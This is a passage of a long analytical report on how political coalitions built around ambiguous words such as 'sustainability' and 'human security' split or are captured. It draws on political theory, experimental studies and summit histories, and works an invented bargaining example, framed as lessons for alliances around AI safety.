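# Movements united by an ambiguous shared word: why they split or are captured, and what this means for AI safety's alliances

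## How can one word hold together groups that want different things?

Political movements often name themselves after a word that their members understand differently. Environmentalists and manufacturers have both argued for "sustainability", aid agencies and foreign ministries for "human security", and children's charities and police forces for "online safety". Philosophers, political scientists and communication scholars have studied such words since the 1950s. Most think vagueness can help a movement grow, but they disagree about how, and about what happens when someone has to decide what the word requires.

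A *shared word* is a term that several groups use to name their common cause while meaning different things by it. The groups form a *coalition* when they keep their own organisations but act together for some purpose. A coalition *splits* when its members disagree over what the shared word requires and stop acting together, or work against each other. *Capture* happens when an outside interest, often the industry the coalition wanted to regulate, gains control of what the word means in practice. Capture can be hard for members to notice because they still meet and use the same word.

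A *separate deal* is an offer that gives one ally what it wants from the shared word and leaves other allies with nothing or worse off. Suppose the US Congress offers child-protection groups a bill that creates a duty of care, a legal obligation on a company to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm to its users. The bill also contains preemption, meaning that it overrides state laws on the same matter. The child-protection groups would gain a rule they have long wanted, but an ally that had spent years winning state laws would lose them.

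In AI politics the shared word is "safety", and this report refers often to two communities with a claim to it. AI safety is the research and advocacy community concerned mainly with severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control. AI ethics is the community concerned mainly with discrimination, accountability, labour conditions and concentrated power in the way companies and governments use AI now.

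### Why a vague word attracts allies

The philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, asked why people keep arguing about what counts as art, democracy or a Christian life when no argument ever settles it. Gallie begins his answer with an invented sport, similar to skittles, that has no points or judges. The title of "the champions" belongs to whichever team plays best. One team relies on speed, another on direction, others on height or spin. Every team's supporters call their own side the champions, and because good bowling involves all of these qualities, no general rule can show that any of them is wrong.

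Gallie drew seven conditions for an essentially contested concept from the example. People use such a concept to give credit for something they value. That thing has several parts, which people can reasonably rank in different orders, and what counts as success can change unpredictably with circumstances. Each side also knows that others dispute its use of the term, and has some grasp of their criteria. Democracy fits this description. Some people put the power to remove a government first, others equal access to office, and others the constant participation of citizens. Bowker (2026), in *When I say essentially contested concept*, finds the same pattern in medical professionalism, where one camp stresses doctors' autonomy and another their accountability, and both claim the physician William Osler as an ancestor.

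The remaining two conditions matter most for a coalition, because Gallie added them to distinguish a real dispute from two unrelated causes that share a name. First, all sides must trace their use of the term to an exemplar whose authority they accept, as very different movements trace theirs to the French Revolution. Second, it must be plausible that the rivalry between them develops what the exemplar began. Allies can learn from each other's version of the cause if they meet both conditions, but they have little more than a label in common if they don't.

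Bringing the disagreement into the open could help or harm an alliance. Gallie hoped that people who saw their dispute as permanent would take rival views more seriously and argue better. But he also recognised that people who expect to convert their opponents have a reason to keep talking, and that once they lose that hope they may make "a ruthless decision to cut the cackle". Gallie set this risk aside as a question of cause and effect, not of the concept's logic. An organiser deciding whether to raise the disagreement at the founding meeting has to consider it.

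Gallie's disputants are sincere, and none of them chose the vagueness. In a 1984 article, the communication scholar Eric Eisenberg examined strategic ambiguity, which means leaving a term vague on purpose so that people with different aims can support it. Against the usual advice to communicate clearly, Eisenberg argued that ambiguity lets an organisation contain different views without breaking up, makes change easier, and preserves the position of those who already have privileges. According to a review of later research by Cappellaro et al. (2023), listeners fill in a vague goal with their own, feel an affinity with the speaker, and become more willing to cooperate. In one merger that the review recounts, drafters removed details from successive versions of an agreement about which site would offer which services, so that people would feel comfortable signing it.

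Cappellaro et al. explain that the same vagueness lets a speaker, having committed to nothing definite, later reject any inconvenient reading or leave a partnership without losing face. Critics have therefore asked who gets to interpret a vague message. The Institute for Public Relations' *Ambiguous Communication* summarises a 1996 workplace study by Annette Markham in which employees adopted their managers' reading of a message instead of forming a variety of their own, though they were aware of the message's problems. If that holds outside one workplace, a vague word favours whichever ally, regulator or company has the standing to define it, and that is how capture would begin. Research on organisations has not settled whether ambiguity helps or hinders collective action. Jarzabkowski, Sillince and Shaw (2010) contrast one literature that treats it as an obstacle with another that treats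 it as a resource.

Ernesto Laclau, an Argentine political theorist, traced the bond between such groups to a shared opponent rather than to the word itself. In his work from the 1990s and in *On Populist Reason* (2005), the groups start with separate demands. Workers want higher wages, tenants want lower rents, and students want a free press. When one regime refuses them all, the refusal gives them something in common. One demand then comes to stand for the whole list, and the more demands it stands for, the less specific its meaning becomes. Laclau called the resulting term an empty signifier. One of his examples was the Polish trade union Solidarity, where the Gdańsk shipyard workers' demands came to represent the hopes of a much wider opposition. On this account, a coalition is in danger when its opponent stops refusing everyone alike. A government that lowers rents and grants nothing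 else weakens the bond, even if nobody disputes what the word means.

Laclau's groups know that they are on the same side. The Dutch political scientist Maarten Hajer, in *The Politics of Environmental Discourse* (1995), described coalitions whose members need not know this. Hajer compared the British and Dutch controversies over acid rain and found scientists, officials and campaigners repeating the same "story-lines", short accounts that simplify a complex problem. A discourse coalition, in Hajer's term, consists of the story-lines, the people who repeat them and the practices in which they do so. Its members may never meet, and may repeat the same sentence for unrelated reasons. Many shared words probably start this way, years before any joint campaign. Because nobody founded the shared vocabulary, there are no founders to object when a ministry writes its own version into its procedures.

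The political scientists Béland and Cox (2016) emphasise the organiser's role. They define a coalition magnet as an ambiguous, attractive idea that political organisers use to build a coalition, such as sustainability, social inclusion or solidarity. Ambiguity alone is not enough. *Ideas, Coalition Magnets and Policy Change* (Mohun Himmelweit and Lee, 2022) sets out the three processes that Béland and Cox describe: organisers frame an idea in a new way, important figures in the policy process legitimise it by promoting it, and the idea then brings together people who had thought their interests opposed, or engages people who had no view before.

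Mohun Himmelweit and Lee applied this to the expansion of childcare in four countries that had long left the care of small children to families. On their reading of the policy documents, politicians in Germany and South Korea presented childcare as an answer to several national problems at once, and conservatives came to support or at least accept it. English politicians linked it to a scattered set of government priorities, and Japanese politicians mainly to the low birth rate. Spending then grew more in Germany and Korea than in England and Japan. The share of children under three in childcare rose from 17% to 38% in Germany between 2005 and 2018, and from 38% to 63% in Korea between 2010 and 2018, while in England it barely moved from 37%. Japan fits this pattern less well because its share doubled from 16% to 32%, close to Germany's, so the contrast between those two countries is more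 in spending than in enrolment.

The same organiser can also succeed with one vague idea and fail with another. In *Policy change and the persuasive potential of polysemic ideas*, Tubakovic and Cino Pagliarello compare two slogans of the European Commission. "Europe of Knowledge" won the member states over to closer cooperation in education. "Solidarity" drew their attention to asylum at the southern border but did not produce agreement on a new system for distributing asylum seekers. Tubakovic and Cino Pagliarello attribute the difference to trust and habits of collaboration, which the asylum negotiations lacked, though they offer the two cases as illustrations, not as a strict test. The stakes also differed. Cooperation in education can benefit every member state, whereas a distribution system assigns people to particular countries, and it is harder to win agreement with a vague word when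 everyone can tell in advance who will lose.

### Do people notice, and does vagueness win support?

The theories differ on whether allies know that they mean different things by the same word. Gallie's disputants know, Eisenberg's speaker knows but the audience may not, and in Hajer's discourse coalition perhaps nobody does. *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (Marti, Wu and colleagues, 2023) measured how aware people are of such differences, using words much simpler than "justice" or "safety".

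Each of 1,799 Americans recruited online received one target, either an animal such as a finch or a politician such as Joe Biden. Participants saw 36 pairs of other animals or politicians and chose which of each pair was more like the target, such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. They saw every pair twice, and each time they also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them. People gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases, but two people picked at random agreed with each other only about half the time. A statistical model that groups people with similar answers found between 5 and 13 distinct versions of each animal concept in the sample, and between 9 and 19 for each politician. In a second experiment, 1,000 people answered yes or no to questions such as whether a finch is smart, and the model again found several versions of every concept.

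Participants' guesses about how many others agreed with them are the result most relevant to coalitions. Across most of the range of actual agreement, they guessed about two thirds. Even when almost nobody else gave their answer, most participants believed they were in the majority. Their guesses became more accurate only when actual agreement was very high.

It is debatable how much of this applies to political alliances. Two people who disagree about whether a penguin resembles a chicken more than a whale still mean the same bird, so the number of versions of a concept is weak evidence of how many meanings a movement's slogan has. Marti and colleagues also tested individuals from a fairly homogeneous pool who had no reason to find out what anyone else thought. The staff of advocacy groups, by contrast, read each other's position papers and negotiate joint letters line by line. Their members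 and donors mostly do not, so the overestimate of agreement probably applies better to them. A coalition's leaders may therefore know about the disagreement while its supporters learn of it from the newspapers when a bill appears.

The best evidence on whether vagueness wins support comes from elections. *Ambiguity in election games* models this formally. A vague candidate can let voters with different preferences each hope to get what they most want, even if their hopes are inconsistent with one another. For example, if three groups each see a 60% chance that their own reading will prevail, and only one reading can, their expectations add up to 180%.

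*The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity* (Tomz and Van Houweling, 2009) tested how vagueness affects a candidate's support, using a nationally representative sample of 1,001 American adults. Respondents placed themselves on a seven-point scale from a large increase in government services to a large decrease. They then chose between a precise candidate, who named one point, and a vague one, who might promise to increase services without saying how much. Only half the respondents saw party labels. Many respondents also faced the same choice with the vague candidate replaced by a precise one at the middle of the vague range, which allowed a direct comparison of support for the two.

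Vagueness did candidates little harm and brought them small gains. It raised a candidate's support by 0.8 percentage points without party labels and 2.1 points with them, though the margin of error on the first figure easily includes zero. The gain was clearest among voters of the candidate's own party. It was 5.3 points overall and about 10 points when the two candidates were roughly equally close to the voter. These voters also guessed that their own party's vague candidates stood closer to them than the middle of the stated range. They did not place the other party's vague candidates correspondingly farther away, and vagueness on balance neither won nor lost those candidates their votes.

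So people give the benefit of the doubt to a vague speaker they already see as one of their own, which agrees with what Tubakovic and Cino Pagliarello found about trust. But the evidence is thin in places. The own-party figure comes from 114 respondents, of whom seven switched towards the vague candidate and one switched away. The experiment covered one issue and described the vague candidate neutrally, and no rival called the candidate evasive. Simas later ran an experiment on a real case, Kamala Harris's unclear position on health care before the 2020 election (*Medicare for All, Some, or None?*). The ambiguity gave Harris little or no advantage over two leading rivals for the Democratic nomination, and among some respondents it hurt her in the comparison with Elizabeth Warren.

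Another result from Tomz and Van Houweling suggests that vagueness may attract organisations less than it attracts voters. Without party labels, respondents who were extremely sure of their own position were about 9 points less likely to choose the vague candidate, although the margin of error just reaches zero. An advocacy group with a policy department is nearly always sure of its position. It may still join a vaguely named coalition for the members, funding or access to ministers, but wishful reading of the name is then a weaker explanation for why it joined.

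### Agreement on the measure

In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a different way for people who disagree to act together. He began with judges, who have to decide cases jointly and in limited time. They often agree on which party should win, and sometimes on a modest reason for it, while disagreeing about the deeper theory. An incompletely theorized agreement in this sense is agreement on a particular measure among people who disagree about the reasons for it. For example, one legislator may vote to protect a wetland for the sake of the birds and another because it keeps floodwater out of the town.

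Members of a coalition under a shared word, by contrast, agree on the abstraction and disagree about what it requires. Sunstein also observed that people can accept a general principle, such as racial equality, while disagreeing about a particular policy, such as affirmative action. Such agreement leaves the hard part, deciding what the principle requires, to whoever applies it later.

Both arrangements have weaknesses. Parties that agree on one measure may not agree on the next, and once the law passes they may have no reason to meet again. Their agreement does make a separate deal harder to construct, because they have all already said they want the same thing. A shared word can keep people together across many issues and many years, but its ambiguity becomes a problem when someone drafts a clause. The two arrangements can also mix. Mohun Himmelweit and Lee describe how German conservatives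 and social democrats united around a fairly definite policy, more childcare places, which each could support for its own reasons. They call it a coalition magnet, but it comes close to what Sunstein had in mind, and that may be part of why it lasted.

### An illustration with ten measures

In this invented example, a shared word covers ten possible measures. Group A accepts measures 1 to 4, group B accepts 3 to 8, and group C accepts 7 to 10. All three sincerely endorse the word because each accepts several of the measures it covers. Yet no measure suits all three. A and B both accept measures 3 and 4, B and C both accept 7 and 8, and A and C have no measure in common.

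A government that offers measure 7 wins over B and C but not A. Offering measure 4 instead wins over A and B but not C. B is part of every deal that can win over two groups, so it has a strong position inside the coalition and is the ally the others most need to keep loyal.

Since no single measure will do, the coalition can win together only with a package, say measures 4 and 7 in one law. A has to tolerate 7 for the sake of 4, and C has to tolerate 4 for the sake of 7. Now the government offers measure 7 alone. Let *d* be what this separate deal is worth to a group, *v* what the joint victory would be worth to it, and *p* the chance of that victory if the group refuses the deal. The group does better by accepting when

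*d* > *p* × *v*.

Suppose A and B each value measure 4 at 60 points, B and C each value measure 7 at 40, and the package has a 30% chance of passing. If a group has pledged to refuse separate deals and would lose *c* in reputation, funding or members by breaking the pledge, the condition becomes *d* − *c* > *p* × *v*.

| Group | Worth of the package (*v*) | *p* × *v* | Worth of measure 7 alone (*d*) | Choice without a pledge | Pledge cost above which it refuses |
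|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 18 | 0 | refuses | none needed |
| B | 100 | 30 | 40 | accepts | 10 |
| C | 40 | 12 | 40 | accepts | 28 |

B would get 100 points from the package and only 40 from the offer, but it accepts the offer because a certain 40 is better than a 30% chance of 100. If B would lose 15 points for breaking a pledge, the offer is worth only 25, less than the 30 it can expect from holding out, so B refuses. The same pledge does not stop C from accepting. The offer already includes everything C wants from the package, so without a pledge C would accept unless joint victory were certain. Even after losing 15 points for breaking the pledge, C would have 25, more than the 12 it can expect from holding out.

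Once C leaves, B may leave too. If B thinks the package has only a 10% chance without C, holding out is worth 10 points and the deal is worth 25, so B takes the deal. A pledge that would have held B if C had stayed therefore fails because it was too weak to hold C. If breaking the pledge instead loses a group 30 points, the deal is worth only 10 points to either group. C then stays for its expected 12, and B has no reason to leave.

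If C signs such a pledge and keeps it, it can expect 12 points. If it stays free, it can expect 40 points times the chance that someone will offer it measure 7, so C does better by signing only if that chance is below 30%. A group with good prospects of its own deal will therefore resist a binding promise, and the coalition may learn something from its reluctance. But the chance of an offer may depend on the coalition itself, since a government has little reason to offer a deal to a group that threatens nobody.

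The condition also simplifies by assuming that accepting the deal ends B's hopes for measure 4. If B sees one chance in ten of winning that measure later, the deal is worth 46 points to it, and the cost needed to hold B rises from 10 to 16. Groups also rarely know *p*, and they may disagree about it as much as about the word. A group that puts the chance of joint victory at 50% would refuse an offer that its ally, at 30%, would accept, even if both want the same things.

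## What happened to the coalition behind "sustainability"?

Béland and Cox count sustainability among their coalition magnets. Redclift (2005), in *Sustainable Development (1987–2005)*, found that multinational companies, local housing associations and campaigners for equality between nations all used "sustainable development" to justify what they did.

Conservationists brought the phrase into international policy with the *World Conservation Strategy* (1980). The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) prepared it with money and advice from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and the World Wildlife Fund (WWF), and with contributions from governments and non-governmental organisations (NGOs). The STEPS Centre's *The World Conservation Strategy* lists its objectives as maintaining the ecological processes that support life, preserving genetic diversity, and using species and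 ecosystems sustainably. IUCN argued that people seeking economic development had to accept that resources were limited and that future generations would need them. Talbot, IUCN's director-general, presented the same message in *The World's Conservation Strategy*, and admitted that people had used the word "conservation" itself to mean many different things.

A message about limits had little to offer governments whose citizens lacked food and electricity. In 1983 the UN General Assembly set up the World Commission on Environment and Development, chaired by the Norwegian politician Gro Harlem Brundtland, which published its findings as *Our Common Future* (1987). Brundtland's foreword says that "environment" had come to sound naive in some political circles, while many people in international affairs dismissed "development" as a matter for aid specialists. A phrase that joined the two could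 interest finance ministers, which neither word had done alone.

The commission defined sustainable development as development that "meets the needs of the present without ...". It gave "overriding priority" to the essential needs of the world's poor. It recognised limits, but described them as depending on technology and social organisation, which people can improve. The leading allies knew from the start that the term was ambiguous. The commissioners wrote that "interpretations will vary", though they hoped for a consensus on the basic concept, and American environment, development and population groups had already told the commission's hearing in Ottawa that agreeing on a definition remained a challenge.

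| Ally | What the commission offered | What the definition left open |
|---|---|---|
| Conservationists | A duty to conserve species and the natural systems that support life | Which forests may a country use up, and how much of them? |
| Poorer countries | Priority for the needs of the poor, and faster growth | Who pays, and must rich countries consume less? |
| Governments and firms seeking growth | A "new era of economic growth" | Who decides whether growth is clean enough, and who enforces it? |

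The commission estimated that developing countries needed income per head to rise by at least 3% a year. In a typical poor country with half its people below the poverty line, that rate would reduce the share to a tenth within 18 to 24 years, compared with 51 to 70 years at 1%. Industrial countries could grow by 3–4% a year, provided they kept shifting towards activities that used less material and energy. Conservationists had therefore joined a coalition whose founding text called for much more production. Many seem to have welcomed it. McNeely, IUCN's chief conservation officer, wrote in *How Conservation Strategies Contribute to Sustainable Development* that governments and the public appeared to have accepted the case for "a marriage of economy and ecology".

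When the commissioners could not agree, they sometimes chose wording that each side could accept. They held different views on nuclear power, but all agreed that it was justifiable only with "solid solutions" to its unsolved problems. Opponents could read this as a ban for the foreseeable future, while supporters could read it as a call for research.

### A forest worth 100 and roads worth 120

In 1985 Jaime da Silva Araujo, a rubber tapper from the Amazon, told the World Commission on Environment and Development that "roads bring destruction under a mask called progress", and asked it to keep such progress to land that people had already cleared. The commission printed his testimony in its report, but also wrote that depleting a forest in one place and extending it in another could be acceptable if planners had allowed for the effects on soil, water and species. Both Araujo and a roads ministry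 could therefore have quoted the report in their favour.

Economists turned this kind of dispute into two tests. Let *M* be the value of manufactured capital such as roads and machines, *H* the value of human capital such as skills and health, and *N* the value of natural capital such as forests, soils and fish stocks. The symbol Δ means the change over a period. Weak sustainability requires that the sum not fall:

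Δ(*M* + *H* + *N*) ≥ 0

Strong sustainability requires that natural capital itself not fall:

Δ*N* ≥ 0

Tregidga, Milne and Kearins explain in *Ramping Up Resistance* that the weak test assumes built capital can replace natural capital and gains to some people can make up for losses to others. Supporters of the strong test reply that some natural capital is critical and has no substitute.

Suppose a country clears a forest worth 100 and builds roads worth 120, after subtracting the cost of construction.

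| Capital | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufactured (*M*) | 500 | 620 | +120 |
| Human (*H*) | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| Natural (*N*) | 200 | 100 | −100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,020 | +20 |

The roads pass the weak test by 20 and fail the strong one by 100. The first result depends on the value given to the forest. If counting flood protection and the rubber tappers' income raises that value to 130, the roads fail the weak test too. If the ministry counts only the timber, at 40, they pass by 80. The commission made a similar complaint about real forestry accounts, which usually left out the cost of regrowing the trees. Allies who have agreed on weak sustainability can therefore have the whole argument again over valuation, where the ministry has an advantage because it keeps the accounts. The sum also ignores who gains, so it rises by 20 even if the tappers lose everything and nobody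 compensates them.

Read literally, the strong test would stop a country from mining any coal unless it added natural capital of equal value elsewhere. The test can also miss a loss. If the ministry plants eucalyptus worth 100 in another province, *N* returns to 200, but any species that lived only in the old forest are gone. Some economists therefore want to protect particular stocks of "critical natural capital", which requires knowing how much use each can bear. Seminar's *Thinking about ecological sustainability* questions whether anyone can know this reliably, because ecosystems do not grow at a fixed rate and a change in one species can have unexpected effects on others.

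The commission's text fits neither test. The commission accepted that countries could use up oil and minerals as long as substitutes arrived in time, which is close to weak sustainability. But it wanted them to conserve species because extinction is permanent, which is close to strong sustainability.

A single scale from weak to strong also hides disagreements among the people at its strong end. Connelly (2007), in *Mapping Sustainable Development as a Contested Concept*, objects that such scales combine protection of nature, social justice and public participation, which need not go together. If the government preserves the forest as a wildlife reserve but evicts the tappers, it meets the strong standard while treating them unjustly. Connelly cites real cases in which authorities put wildlife ahead of people's welfare, and even their rights, in the name of sustainable development. Conservationists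 and forest peoples who are allies against the road can therefore still oppose each other over the reserve.

### From the margin to the centre

Companies took part in the coalition from early on, but their role was peripheral. In *Struggles at the summits*, Ferns and Amaeshi (2019) traced how companies' position changed across three UN Earth Summits in Rio de Janeiro (1992), Johannesburg (2002) and Rio again (2012). They read each summit's official outcome document, along with texts by the environmental group Friends of the Earth and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development, the most prominent business lobby in the field. They also read two UNEP reports from around the 2012 summit and coverage of all three summits in four British and American newspapers.

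Ferns and Amaeshi then labelled every passage about the role of business, using more than 700 codes. They grouped the codes into disputes about how radical the change should be, whether to regulate companies, and whether power should sit at the top or the bottom. They call the radical, pro-regulation, bottom-up side "transformative" and the other side "business-as-usual".

In 1992 the transformative side had the stronger voice, and the role of business was largely undefined. WWF's Richard Tapper wanted strict rules that would hold multinationals to the highest standards abroad. Stephan Schmidheiny, the Swiss billionaire who led the business council's predecessor, told the *Financial Times* that companies could resist the changes and suffer, or anticipate them and profit. He said that to understand sustainable development "and shape it is really in our interest". Andrew Lees of Friends of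 the Earth was already warning that big business was "trying to capture the agenda".

Meanwhile, governments had written Agenda 21, the action plan from Rio, which required little of companies. It contains the word "regulation" 55 times, but never in its chapter on business and industry, which uses "self-regulation" instead. This complicates the story of a later corporate takeover. The US delegation was among those rejecting tighter rules, and companies did not need a central role at the summit for governments to spare them.

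By the time of the Johannesburg summit in 2002, business had an official place. More than 2,000 people from 700 companies attended, including 50 chief executives, and multinationals helped pay for the summit. The UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, said that significant progress required mobilising the corporate sector, and the UN created a new kind of partnership to include it. The summit's plan mentions partnerships 54 times. Greenpeace and BP appeared together at a business council event to support action on climate change. But several environmental groups accused corporate lobbyists of using the summit to recast companies from "polluters" to "partners".

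A vocabulary of "win-win" solutions spread at about the same time, and Ferns and Amaeshi call it centrist because it seemed to reconcile the two sides. The business council wrote in 2002, "It is not 'either/or'." The Brundtland commissioners had warned that solutions which left everyone better off were rare, and that environment and development problems usually produced winners and losers. Much of this warning had been lost, although the definition of "sustainability" had stayed the same.

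At the 2012 summit, officials and companies described business as the "driver" of sustainable development. UNEP promoted a green economy as "a new engine of growth" and expected the private sector to provide most of the investment. The outcome document called for government rules that would "enable business and industry" to act. Greenpeace and WWF had by then softened their earlier criticism of market mechanisms such as emissions trading. The Brazilian group Justiça nos Trilhos still objected, but it had little influence on a centre that now included governments, companies and the larger NGOs. Ferns and Amaeshi call that centre a discourse coalition, adapting Hajer's term, and stress that officials and campaigners helped companies build it.

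Their evidence shows that public language changed, but it is weaker on causes and consequences. They skipped the years between summits, used mainly Western sources, and deliberately chose an outspoken campaign group and the leading business lobby as opposite extremes. The labelling depends on their judgement, and they openly want scholars to challenge the corporate reading. The study also does not measure whether companies polluted more or less than they would have under a stricter definition.

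Redclift gives examples of how companies took up sustainability. The British hardware chain B&Q decided in the mid-1990s that the environment was a central concern for its shareholders, staff and customers. WWF organised a group of companies to make the timber trade more sustainable, and those that met the standards of the Forest Stewardship Council could use its logo. But Redclift also cites evidence that only a small minority of companies that obtain natural resources from far away changed how they operated. A company may want a demanding definition of sustainability if its rivals will find it harder to meet. According to research Redclift cites, American chemical companies promoted methods in Brazil and Mexico that they had developed at home, which could give them an advantage over local competitors.

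### Was the vagueness useful?

Governments have also used "sustainability" to contain domestic disputes. *Strategic ambiguity as a discourse practice* (Leitch and Davenport, 2007) examines the word's role in New Zealand's debate on biotechnology, where genetic modification had bitterly divided the country. It treats "sustainability" as a keyword that could link the opposed positions. A biotechnology company might take the word to mean a crop that needs less pesticide, while an organic grower might take it to mean a countryside free of modified crops. Both could support a strategy for "sustainable" biotechnology, but a decision to release a modified crop would disappoint the grower.

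The Indian researcher Sharachchandra Lélé argued in 1991 that such vagueness would eventually weaken the idea, while accepting that its breadth gave it political strength. According to a Washington State University summary, Lélé separated three senses of "sustainability": keeping anything going, preserving the ecological basis of human life, and preserving its social basis. A minister who promises "sustainable growth" may mean only growth that continues. Lélé wanted supporters to say what they meant to sustain and for whom, and expected the idea to be of little use in guiding policy until they did.

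Redclift traced the trouble to the word "needs". Each generation has different needs, partly because development changes them, so nobody can know exactly what future generations will need. Societies also disagree about what counts as a need. One may include clean air, while another accepts pollution for the sake of higher incomes. Letting each society decide for itself avoids a quarrel, but does not help when one country's consumption damages another's forests. By 2005, Redclift thought, people usually attached the term "sustainability" to existing policies that could benefit from "re-branding".

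*What Is Sustainable Development?* (Kates, Parris and Leiserowitz, 2005) defends the ambiguity as creative, because people in very different places could adapt a few common principles to their own circumstances. It also points to the institutions and agreements that had grown up around the idea. This defense has some merit. The Brundtland commission had asked governments to consider a treaty on species, and five years later, at Rio, governments opened the Convention on Biological Diversity for signature, along with the climate convention.

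The treaties are only partial evidence that a vague word helped, though, because delegates had to agree on particular clauses and some might have done so without it. Its clearest contribution was probably to bring environment and development officials into the same negotiations. The record after Rio was also poor. *Sustainable Development* (2020) contrasts world leaders' near-universal support in 1992 with their failure to match it with action as the environment continued to deteriorate.

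Connelly argues that a better definition would not end the argument. Following the political theorist Michael Jacobs, Connelly treats sustainable development as an essentially contested concept in Gallie's sense. The rivals share the Brundtland definition as their exemplar. The strong and weak tests each develop that definition by making part of it more exact, while an advertisement that calls an unchanged product sustainable adds nothing to it. Connelly wants campaigners to discuss the differences openly, because an undefined goal is a weak one and those who want both justice and environmental protection need to see where the two conflict.

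### Green growth, degrowth and the US rejection

People who would once have been allies now disagree about the oldest of the open questions, how much growth is compatible with protecting nature. Supporters of green growth think that an economy can keep expanding while its environmental damage falls. Supporters of degrowth think that rich countries should plan to produce and consume less. Many of them see the phrase "sustainable development" as part of the problem. The economist Herman Daly called it an oxymoron, and Tregidga and colleagues associate the same view with the degrowth movement.

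Their central disagreement is about speed. An economy growing at 3% a year doubles in about 24 years. To halve its environmental damage in that time, it has to cut the damage from each unit of output by about three quarters, compared with half for an economy that stays the same size. Green growth supporters expect cleaner technology and better policy to achieve the larger cut. Degrowth supporters doubt that these can work fast enough, or across all kinds of damage at once. The two sides also disagree about measurement, because a country may appear cleaner after its factories move abroad. Redclift reports that the sociologist Stephen Bunker warned of this and also argued that products containing less material can do proportionally more harm. But degrowth has a political difficulty that green growth avoids, because it means asking voters in rich countries to accept less and would leave out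 the finance ministries and companies that Brundtland's phrase had brought in.

Governments have mostly taken the side of green growth. In 2015 all UN members adopted 17 Sustainable Development Goals, which include economic growth as well as climate action and protecting life on land. But in March 2025 the US representative told the UN General Assembly that the United States "rejects and denounces" the goals, and objected that their neutral language advanced a programme of "soft global governance". In January 2026 President Trump ordered withdrawal from 66 international bodies, including the climate convention and IUCN, the organisation that had launched the phrase "sustainable development" in 1980.

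This differs from Rio in 1992, where the phrase was vague enough for the US delegation to accept it while refusing the regulation. By 2025 the administration had rejected the word too. Opponents, like supporters, can give a vague term their own meaning, and the administration read the goals as a threat to national sovereignty. On Laclau's account, an opponent who rejects all the allies alike should draw them closer together. But companies can instead drop the word and pursue the profitable parts of the programme under another name.

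### Capture, split or success?

"Capture" is a fair description of what happened to the demands made on companies in the name of sustainability. Campaigners at Rio wanted binding rules for multinationals, and twenty years later the UN was asking governments to help business lead. But the business reading had support in the founding text, because the World Commission on Environment and Development had addressed private enterprise directly and built its programme on growth. "Hijacked", a favourite word of the critics, therefore fits less well, since it implies that companies seized something that had been out of their reach. It is also unclear how much the campaigners lost, because the US delegation refused regulation in 1992 and strict rules may have had little chance even if no company had attended.

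The split was smaller and came later. As the phrase's meaning moved towards markets, the larger NGOs stayed close to governments and business, while more radical groups lost influence and the degrowth movement rejected it. Partnership worked partly like a separate deal, since some organisations got access and a share in projects while others got nothing they had asked for. Ferns and Amaeshi do not show that access was why Greenpeace or WWF changed position. Either may have concluded that emissions trading was better than waiting for rules that governments would not pass.

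The word succeeded in getting environment and development onto the same agenda. It brought almost every government to Rio and was still the name of the UN's main programme almost thirty years after the Brundtland report. Its effect on the environment is much harder to establish, because nobody can observe the same decades without it. We know least about whether it helped the poorer countries, whose needs were supposed to come first. Ferns and Amaeshi's study is the best account of how control of the word shifted, but they acknowledge that they relied on Western texts and neglected poverty and the rights of indigenous peoples. Their study therefore contains little about the countries that had the most to gain from the original bargain.

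## What happened to the coalition behind "human security"?

"Security" was an ambiguous word long before the phrase "human security" existed. Wolfers (1952), in *"National Security" as an Ambiguous Symbol*, described how both sides of an American dispute over the St. Lawrence Seaway, a shipping route, appealed to the nation's security. Supporters mainly stressed the route's value for wartime defence, while some opponents warned that an enemy could easily attack it. Wolfers thought that popular phrases like "national security" may let everyone "label whatever policy he favors with an attractive and possibly deceptive name".

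Wolfers defined security as the absence of threats to what a nation already has and values or, subjectively, the absence of fear for those things. Governments that share this goal can still disagree about what to protect, how much protection is enough and how to obtain it. In 1919 France wanted lasting military superiority over Germany, while President Wilson thought that fair treatment would give the Germans less reason to attack again. More security also means higher taxes or lost social benefits, and an arms build-up can alarm other countries into arming too. Wolfers therefore thought a call for national security meant little until the speaker specified how much security and by what means.

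But Wolfers did not think the phrase was empty. People who called for national security usually assumed that listeners would think of military power. Anyone who wanted to use "security" for something else would have to overcome that assumption.

### From food and health to the Security Council

The UN Development Programme (UNDP) introduced "human security" when the end of the Cold War promised savings on arms. Its *Human Development Report 1994* (1994) defined the term around people instead of territory, and development instead of weapons. It listed seven categories: economic, food, health, environmental, personal, community and political security. The principal author, the economist Mahbub ul Haq, described human security as "a child that did not die, a disease that did not spread" (quoted in Tadjbakhsh, 2014). UNDP wanted governments to devote 20% of their budgets and 20% of foreign aid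 to human development, and to pay for a global fund out of what they saved on arms. The word "security" let UNDP present clinics and food supplies as a better use of defence money.

Suhrke (2014), in *Human Security 15 Years after Lysøen*, explains how the term reached foreign ministries. Canada was campaigning for a seat on the UN Security Council for 1999–2000 and made human security the first of its three themes. Norway, which wanted a seat for the following term, hosted a meeting on the island of Lysøen in May 1998, where the two countries signed a joint declaration. Canada won its seat. In February 1999, after it had joined the Council, officials and academics from both countries met in Ottawa to work out what human security meant. Suhrke, who attended, doubts that the meeting produced great results, but thinks that the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, and his colleagues were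 genuinely committed to the idea.

Other governments soon joined them in the Human Security Network. Peace Magazine's *Handling Human Security* (1999) reproduces the chairman's summary of a meeting that ten governments attended in May 1999, with South Africa observing. Their agenda ranged from landmines and small arms to the sexual exploitation of children and the target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid. Campaign groups also had reasons to take part. *Should Canada revisit the Human Security Agenda?* (Small, 2016) reports that Canada's foreign ministry set aside $10 million for a programme that paid Canadian and international groups to develop new ideas.

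### Freedom from fear and freedom from want

The allies disagreed about which threats to put first. Canada and Norway concentrated on "freedom from fear", meaning protection from violence. Japan preferred a broader reading that gave more weight to "freedom from want", which includes protection from poverty and disease.

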